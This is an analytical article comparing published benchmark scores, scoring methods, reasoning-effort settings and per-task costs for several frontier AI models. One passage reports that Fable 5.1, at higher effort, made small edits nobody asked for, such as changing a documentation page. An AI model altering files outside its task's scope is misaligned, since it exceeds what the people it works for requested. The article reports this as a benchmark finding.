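Meta's table has no rows for SWE-bench Pro, CursorBench, FrontierSWE or Terminal-Bench-Science. It includes AutomationBench and OSWorld 2.0, but its scores for Opus 5 differ from Anthropic's, so the two companies' tests were not the same. Muse Spark 1.3's only score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the 32% that Artificial Analysis measured in Muse Code.

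Anthropic's own Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs look reliable, since its 52.3% for Opus 5 is close to the 51.8% on the public leaderboard. Sol's 37.3% comes from that leaderboard, where it ran in Codex at max effort, while Fable 5.1 ran in a stripped-down mode of Claude Code. Fable 5.1's 18.5-point lead over Sol is therefore partly a comparison of tools. In Artificial Analysis's runs, which used mini-swe-agent for both models, the lead was about 12 points.

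The margin of error on this test is larger than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points per model, which is what the usual formula gives if all 990 of Fable 5.1's attempts are independent. But Fable 5.1 made 15 attempts at each of only 66 tasks, so the standard error could be as high as 6 points. Even at 6 points, Fable 5.1's lead over Sol would be about two standard errors, but its 3.5-point lead over Opus 5 is too small to mean much.

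The SWE-bench Pro gap is harder to judge because Anthropic took competitors' scores from their developers' publications and from leaderboards, and doesn't give the settings behind Sol's 64.6%.

Fable 5.1 scores lower than Opus 5 on some benchmarks. It trails by 0.4 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, and by 4.7 on SWE-bench Multimodal, where the problem descriptions include screenshots and design sketches. It also trails by 2.8 points on Toolathlon Verified, a test of using office and web tools, though Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its safety filters on and Opus 5 with them off.

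### Why the AutomationBench scores don't fit together

Anthropic reports a score of 31.4% for Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench, and Meta's table at launch listed Muse Spark 1.3 at 49.4%. The scores of the other two models show that this gap doesn't mean Meta's model is far better at business workflows.

| Model | Anthropic's system card | Meta's table at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4 | – |
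| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 46.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 49.4 |

By the same reasoning, Sol would score 15 points higher than Fable 5.1, although it scores 12 points lower in Anthropic's table. The two companies' scores for Opus 5 differ by 23 points. Both list it at max effort, so the effort setting doesn't explain the difference.

The most likely cause is that the companies used different tasks. Anthropic took its figures from the official leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. IntuitionLabs reports that Meta's test had 600 workflows, the same number as in the public set of tasks for research. The private set has 657. According to the documentation for EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, scores on the public tasks are only a rough guide to the official ones.

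The scoring could differ too, which matters a great deal on this benchmark. One of Zapier's example tasks asks the model to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right teams. The customer database has three companies with similar names, the spreadsheets contain outdated exchange rates and customer categories, and the rules for whom to notify are in an email that the model has to find. Three of the six checks test whether the model updated the right deal, emailed the executive team and emailed the support team about an open complaint. The other three test whether it avoided emailing specific other teams.

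Suppose a model does everything correctly but misses the complaint, so it never emails support. It would score zero on the official leaderboard, because every check must pass. With partial credit, which Zapier uses only for diagnosis, it would get five checks out of six, or 83%. Artificial Analysis uses a third method, described in its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). It counts the share of objectives a model completes without breaking a rule, which here would be two out of three, or 67%.

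The same private tasks can therefore produce very different scores. Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, scored 17% on Zapier's leaderboard and 48.6% with Artificial Analysis. Safety filters account for part of the difference. When a filter stopped Fable 5, it got zero for the task on Zapier's leaderboard, while in Artificial Analysis's test Opus 4.8 took over, which happened on about 18% of tasks. But if the filters intervened equally often in both tests, full marks on those tasks would have raised the Zapier score only to about 35%. The rest of the gap must come mainly from the scoring method.

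Meta probably didn't use plain partial credit for completed steps. Fable 5 completed 73% of the objectives on the private tasks, so Opus 5 should have scored well above 50% under that method. Strict scoring on an easier set of public tasks would fit Meta's figures better, though neither IntuitionLabs nor Tenten says which scoring method or tools Meta used.

Opus 5 and Sol appear in both tables, so their scores can be used to roughly estimate Muse Spark 1.3's official score. The official score is 53% of the score in Meta's table for Opus 5 and 42% for Sol. At those ratios, Muse Spark 1.3 would score between 21% and 26%, behind Fable 5.1. This is a guess, but it shows how unreliable the 18-point lead is.

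Fable 5.1's safety filter refused steps in many tasks, and Opus 5 completed those steps. Zapier says that Opus 5 handled 260 of the 657 tasks, about 40%, and that its completions count toward Fable 5.1's score of 31.4%. Zapier leaves this result out of its rankings by business area because it isn't directly comparable with the others. The AI company Vellum noted that using Opus 5 as a fallback helps explain why Fable 5.1 scored nearly twice as high as Fable 5, which got zeros for its refusals.

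### Using Opus 5 as a link between tables

Opus 5 appears in both companies' tables, but results against it can't rank two other models that both beat it, because either one could be the stronger.

Comparing Muse Spark 1.3 with Fable 5.1 by their leads over Opus 5 can be very misleading, as results on Terminal-Bench show. In Artificial Analysis's runs of version 4.0, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 23 points below Opus 5 and 26 below Fable 5.1. The two models might seem about equal from the companies' own tables, where Muse Spark 1.3 leads Opus 5 by 2.1 points on version 2.1 (Meta's table) and Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 3.5 points on version 4.0 (Anthropic's).

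The link is more useful when both tables use nearly the same test and Opus 5 falls between the other two. This happens with the partial-credit score on OSWorld 2.0. Fable 5.1's lead over Muse Spark 1.3 can then be estimated by adding two smaller differences:

(Fable 5.1 − Opus 5) + (Opus 5 − Muse Spark 1.3) = (77.9 − 75.4) + (68.3 − 66.9) = 3.9 points.

Fable 5.1's score is 11 points higher than Muse Spark 1.3's, but most of that gap comes from a change in the test. Opus 5 scored 7.1 points higher in Anthropic's test than in Meta's table. Anthropic used an August version of the tasks with later corrections, and warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with those on earlier versions.

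On full completion, the same calculation gives Fable 5.1 a lead of only 1.5 points, because Muse Spark 1.3 was slightly ahead of Opus 5 in Meta's table. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, so each of the four scores behind that estimate could have a standard error of more than 4 points. The estimate also assumes that the corrected tasks would have raised Muse Spark 1.3's score as much as they raised Opus 5's. Fable 5.1 may be ahead on OSWorld 2.0, but these scores don't establish that it is.

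GDPval-AA v2 is the exception. Fable 5.1's rating of 1853 and Muse Spark 1.3's 1754 can be compared directly, because Artificial Analysis produced the ratings in both tables and Opus 5 is rated 1824 in each. On the conventional Elo scale, a 99-point gap means judges would prefer Muse Spark 1.3's work to Fable 5.1's in about 36% of pairings. Muse Spark 1.3 is clearly behind, but close enough to be called "competitive".

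### Cursor and Proximal

Two of the results Anthropic reports come from outside companies that ran every model in the same harness. They are better evidence than Anthropic's own runs for comparing Fable 5.1 with Sol, but neither includes a score for Muse Spark 1.3.

Cursor builds its benchmark from its own staff's requests and from outside use of the editor, and runs the models in the same agent software its customers use. At max effort, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% and Sol scored 67.2%. At medium effort, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0%. Anthropic gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error, so the 0.8-point difference between that score and Sol's at max is best treated as a tie.

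FrontierSWE v2, from the company Proximal, has much longer tasks. In one, the model must translate Quantum Espresso, a physics program, from Fortran to Rust, and in another it must build graphics software that can run a flight simulator. The strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a single task. Proximal ran every model five times per task at maximum effort and averaged the scores.

Fable 5.1 averaged 0.57, compared with 0.32 for Sol. It had the best score on 22 of the 33 tasks for which every model had a valid result. With so few tasks, chance could explain a difference of a few hundredths, but it is less likely to explain a gap of 0.25.

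These results make Sol a weak stand-in for Fable 5.1. Even if Muse Spark 1.3 is slightly better than Sol at coding, it could still be well behind Fable 5.1 on long projects. The results don't show that it is behind, because Muse Spark 1.3 may do better than Sol on those projects.

### FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench

A code change can pass its tests and still be unwelcome in a project, for example because it is bloated or alters files unrelated to the request. FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench are meant to measure this kind of quality, but there are no published results from either that compare all three models.

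FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, has 150 tasks drawn from changes to open-source projects. Unit tests check whether the code works, and further criteria cover its quality. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 63.6% on the Extended version of FrontierCode 1.1 and 50.9% on the Main version, both at medium effort. Anthropic gives no margins of error and discusses these scores alongside only those of its own older models, so the results aren't direct evidence for or against either of Alexandr Wang's claims.

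Fable 5.1 did worse on FrontierCode at higher effort. Anthropic explains that the model solved more tasks correctly but also made more small changes nobody had asked for, such as editing a documentation page. The benchmark counts any edit outside the task's scope as a failure, even a helpful one. Telling the model to be brief reduced the problem, but Anthropic didn't use that instruction for its reported scores.

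Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench gives two scores. The "basic" score requires only that the code behave correctly, while the "tasteful" score also accounts for bloat and how well the code fits the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge quality, and Snorkel averages their ratings. Using judges from two companies limits how much a judge's preference for its own company's models could affect the result.

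*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that on 30 July, Sol had a tasteful score of 34.7% (33 of 95 tasks) at xhigh effort. The standard error from the choice of tasks is about 5 points, so the 95% margin is roughly 10 points either way. The ranking is about a month older than Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 and includes neither.

Sol and two Claude models tied for first place with 33 completed tasks each, but Ehrenberg found that they had only 13 of those tasks in common. Together, the three completed 55 different tasks. Models with the same score can therefore be good at quite different things, which is another reason not to infer Muse Spark 1.3's rank from its results against Opus 5 or Sol on other tasks.

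### Vals AI and the effect of safety filters

In Vals AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 test, Fable 5.1 scored 85.02%, about level with Sol and six points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3. Fable 5.1's safety filters often stopped it on tasks related to biology or cybersecurity, so Vals AI let Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 take over. They helped with 23 of the 267 attempts. If those 23 count as failures, Fable 5.1's score drops to 79.03%.

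That equals 211 successful attempts, the same number Muse Spark 1.3's score implies. Fable 5.1's entire six-point lead therefore comes from 16 successes in which an Opus model took part.

The lower score probably understates Fable 5.1's ability, because the model might have completed some of those tasks itself if the filters had allowed it. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, five points more than Fable 5.1. The 85.0% is more relevant to customers who have the fallback turned on. In programming ability alone, the result is somewhere between a tie and a six-point lead for Fable 5.1.

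The filters matter much less on Vals AI's broader index, where counting assisted tasks as failures lowers Fable 5.1's launch-day score from 67.87% to 66.85%. Its score is now 63.29%, so comparisons with other models need figures from the same date. The filters have the largest effect on SRE Bench, where other Claude models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Fable 5.1's score there falls from 22.9% to 10.7% without the assisted tasks, so its ranking on such work mostly reflects the fallback arrangement.

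## Reasoning effort, access and cost

Muse Spark 1.3 has a clearer lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on cost than on ability. At xhigh effort, the highest setting available on launch day, it matched Sol's best score on the Intelligence Index and cost 42% less per task. Claude Fable 5.1 scored four or five points higher than Meta's model at that setting but cost five to seven times as much. The max setting, which Meta used for its own table, became available within days at the same token prices and adds one point to the index score.

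### When max became available

On 2 September, developers could choose from five levels of reasoning effort, from minimal to xhigh, which LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, a guide to using the model through LiteLLM's software, calls "the ceiling today". Meta said it would add a higher level, max, after more safety testing. Alexandr Wang told Axios that Meta had increased its investment in safety but had not had to pause any work.

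TechRepublic reported on 4 September that companies still couldn't build on max. A day later, IntuitionLabs reported that Meta had made it available in both Muse Code and the API, so customers seem to have waited about three days. According to Artificial Analysis, max has the same token prices as xhigh. A job can still cost more at max because Meta bills reasoning tokens as output.

Artificial Analysis first scored Muse Spark 1.3 at max reasoning effort when only Meta's partners could use that setting, and it scored 62 on the index. Later scores come from harder versions of the index, so they don't show directly whether the public release is as good as the preview. But Muse Spark 1.3 at max was one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol both at launch and on version 4.3 later that month, so there is no sign that the release was weaker.

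### Scores at each effort level

These are the scores on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, the one in use at launch.

| Effort | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42 | – |
| Low | – | 51 | 58 |
| Medium | – | 56 | – |
| High | – | 57 | – |
| xhigh | 61 | 59 | 65 |
| Max | 62 | 61 | 66 |

Sol scores ten points higher at max reasoning effort than at low, twice the gap between Sol and Fable 5.1 when both run at max. A comparison that omits the effort setting can therefore be misleading. At its default effort, medium, Sol scores 56, six points below Muse Spark 1.3 at max.

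Muse Spark 1.3 leads Sol by two points when both run at xhigh and by one when both run at max. On launch day, the best setting Meta sold tied with the best setting OpenAI sold. The differences in all three comparisons are within the index's margin of error of roughly 2.6 points.

Muse Spark 1.3 scores one point higher at max reasoning effort than at xhigh, mainly because of gains on GDPval-AA v2, which tests office work, and τ³-Banking, which tests customer service. Artificial Analysis found that the model used 62% more reasoning tokens at max than at xhigh on GDPval-AA v2, and 28% more on τ³-Banking.

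In the firm's coding-agent tests, the max reasoning setting improved results far more on SWE-Atlas than on DeepSWE. Meta's lead on SWE-Atlas therefore probably depends more on that setting than its other two coding results do.

### Why equal labels don't mean equal computing

Each company names its own effort settings, such as "low", "xhigh" and "max", and no common standard ties those names to an amount of work. When Artificial Analysis ran the index, Fable 5.1 used 13.1 million output tokens at low effort and 143.7 million at max, about eleven times as many. Sol used 12 million at medium, so OpenAI's medium is closer to Anthropic's low than the names suggest. At those settings, Fable 5.1 scored 58 and Sol scored 56.

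Comparing the models at equal token counts would be fairer than comparing them at the same effort label, but it still wouldn't equalize computation. A larger model does more arithmetic per token, and Meta has not disclosed the size of Muse Spark 1.3. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph can be 100 tokens for one model and 120 for another.

Cost is easier to compare, because a dollar is the same for every model. If one model costs twice as much as another, a customer could choose the cheaper one and spend the difference on a second attempt or a higher effort setting. But price is a poor measure of computing, because it includes the seller's profit margin or subsidy. A comparison at equal cost can show which model is the better purchase, but running each at its best setting, as Meta did, makes more sense for finding out which is more capable.

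With both models at xhigh, Muse Spark 1.3 scores two points higher than Sol on the index at a similar cost per task ($0.55 versus $0.63). Of the reasonably fair index comparisons, this one is the most favorable to Meta.

### What a task costs

Artificial Analysis's cost per task is a weighted average. For each evaluation, the firm adds up the price of all the tokens a model used, divides by the number of tasks, and multiplies by the evaluation's weight in the index:

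cost per task = sum of (weight × cost of the evaluation / number of tasks).

An evaluation with 200 tasks that costs $100 to run averages $0.50 per task. At a weight of 20%, it would add $0.10 to the result.

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task | Cost relative to Muse Spark 1.3, xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 51 | $0.18 | 0.3 times |
| Muse Spark 1.3, xhigh | 61 | $0.55 | 1 |
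| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 59 | $0.63 | 1.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 61 | $0.95 | 1.7 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | 65 | $2.72 | 4.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 66 | $3.76 | 6.8 times |

Muse Spark 1.3 at xhigh was the cheapest model to score 59 or more. The next cheapest was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 59 at $0.58. Sol at low effort cost a third as much as Muse Spark 1.3 but scored ten points lower.

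The saving per task over Sol is smaller than the difference in token prices. Sol's prices are 3.2 times Meta's for input and 4.7 times for output, but Sol cost only 1.7 times as much per task at max effort. Muse Spark 1.3 must therefore have used more tokens per task, roughly twice as many if the two models used similar proportions of input and output.

The table has no cost for Muse Spark 1.3 at max because Meta had not announced a price when Artificial Analysis ran the test. If the cost rose by 62%, as the reasoning did on GDPval-AA v2, it would be about $0.89, slightly less than Sol at max. The actual cost could be higher because the model also took more turns at max, and each turn adds input.

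OpenAI's price cut in August narrowed Muse Spark 1.3's cost advantage over Sol. Artificial Analysis's average token price for Sol appears to reflect the reduced prices, which AWS called promotional. At the original prices, which were 25% higher for input and 50% higher for output, Sol at max would cost roughly $1.20 to $1.40 per task.

Meta charges less for its contributor version, which is for customers who let the company learn from their work. Each of its token prices on Meta's developer page is at least 12.5 times lower than the standard one, so the work that costs $0.55 at standard prices would cost less than five cents. Wang told Axios that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders had chosen this option. Companies with confidential code may not be able to choose it.

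Coding makes up only about a quarter of the index, so these figures are not the cost of a typical programming job. A model that is inexpensive to use for science questions could be expensive to use in a large repository.

### What the extra money buys with Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 costs $1.04 more per task at max than at xhigh and scores one point higher. In an agentic task, the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, and companies charge less for the part their servers have already processed, called cached input. Anthropic cut its price for cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens when it released Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis estimates that the cut saved about $1.40 per task, which implies nearly 1.9 million cached tokens in an average task.

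A customer can also save money by choosing a lower effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists the cost of each of Fable 5.1's five settings on version 4.3.2 of the index. This version has harder tests, so scores are lower.

| Fable 5.1's effort | Index score, version 4.3.2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | $2.37 |
| Medium | 49 | $2.98 |
| High | 51 | $3.91 |
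| xhigh | 53 | $5.98 |
| Max | 53 | $7.63 |

Raising Fable 5.1's reasoning effort from low to high adds four points and $1.54 per task. Going from high to xhigh adds two points and $2.07, and going from xhigh to max adds $1.65 with no gain in the rounded score. On the closely related version 4.3, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 at max and Sol scored 47, so Fable 5.1 at its lowest setting performed about as well as both competitors at their highest.

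Fable 5.1 costs 31% as much at low effort as at max, which makes it look better value than its max price suggests, but it still isn't cheap. If the same ratio held on the September index, Fable 5.1 at low effort would have cost about $1.17 and scored 58. Muse Spark 1.3 at xhigh scored three points more for about half the cost.

By November, Muse Spark 1.3 had lost its lead over Fable 5.1's lowest effort setting. On the newest index, Muse Spark 1.3 at max effort costs $2.39 per task. It scored 36 according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)*, the Portuguese edition of the model's page, and 37 in a later reading. Fable 5.1 scores 38 at low effort, for $4.47 per task. At xhigh, it scores 50 and costs $10.85, about four and a half times as much as Muse Spark 1.3. Max is Muse Spark 1.3's highest setting, so users can't close the 13-point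 gap with Fable 5.1 at xhigh by raising its effort.

Fable 5.1 scores 49 on that index at max, one point less than at xhigh. The difference could be chance, but it means the most expensive setting isn't always the best one to buy or test.

### Fewer tokens or more?

Meta says Muse Spark 1.3 is more efficient than version 1.2, while Artificial Analysis found it more expensive to run. According to IntuitionLabs, Meta's engineers reported that the new version used "~20% fewer tool calls and ~25% fewer tokens" on coding work. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening a file or running a test. Artificial Analysis found that the cost per task at xhigh rose 38%, from $0.40 to $0.55. Token prices had not changed, so the whole increase came from the number and kind of tokens used.

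Both findings can be true, because the workloads differed. Meta's figures come from internal coding workflows. Three of the nine evaluations in the index are agentic, and two of those cover office work and bank customer service. Meta trained version 1.3 on more long coding tasks, so the model may have learned to avoid unnecessary steps when programming while working more persistently on other jobs. Its 12-point gain on τ³-Banking fits this explanation.

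Artificial Analysis found that version 1.3 used about 57% more input tokens on the agentic evaluations but only about 8% more output tokens. Meta reports a single 25% reduction in "tokens", which could mean output alone or input and output together. Even if Meta counted only output tokens, it found a decrease where Artificial Analysis found an increase, so the difference in workload must explain at least part of the disagreement.

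Input can grow much faster than the amount of work because the harness keeps resending the conversation. If every step adds 5,000 tokens, the total input after n steps is

5,000 × n(n + 1) / 2.

A task with 20 steps uses 1.05 million input tokens, although the conversation has only 100,000. With 25 steps, the total is 1.63 million, or 55% more. An increase like the one Artificial Analysis measured could therefore come from the model taking only a quarter more steps. The same arithmetic favors Meta on coding tasks, where cutting the number of steps by 20%, from 20 to 16, reduces total input by 35%.

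Most of the extra input is probably cached, and Meta charges only $0.15 per million tokens for cached input. This helps explain why the cost rose by 38% and not by the full 57%. Output tokens, the most expensive kind, rose only slightly, which also limited the increase.

Muse Spark's cost per task has risen with each recent version. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated about $0.26 for version 1.1 in July, less than half the figure for version 1.3. The July estimate comes from an earlier version of the index, so changes in the tests may account for some of the increase. Scores rose as well, and version 1.3 scored four points higher than 1.2 while costing 15 cents more per task.

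Meta's efficiency claim is plausible for coding, but it is based on the company's measurements of its own work. An outside check would run both versions on the same programming tasks at the same effort, count input, cached input and output tokens separately, and include the cost of failed attempts. Until someone does that, it is uncertain whether switching from version 1.2 would cut a customer's bill by a quarter.
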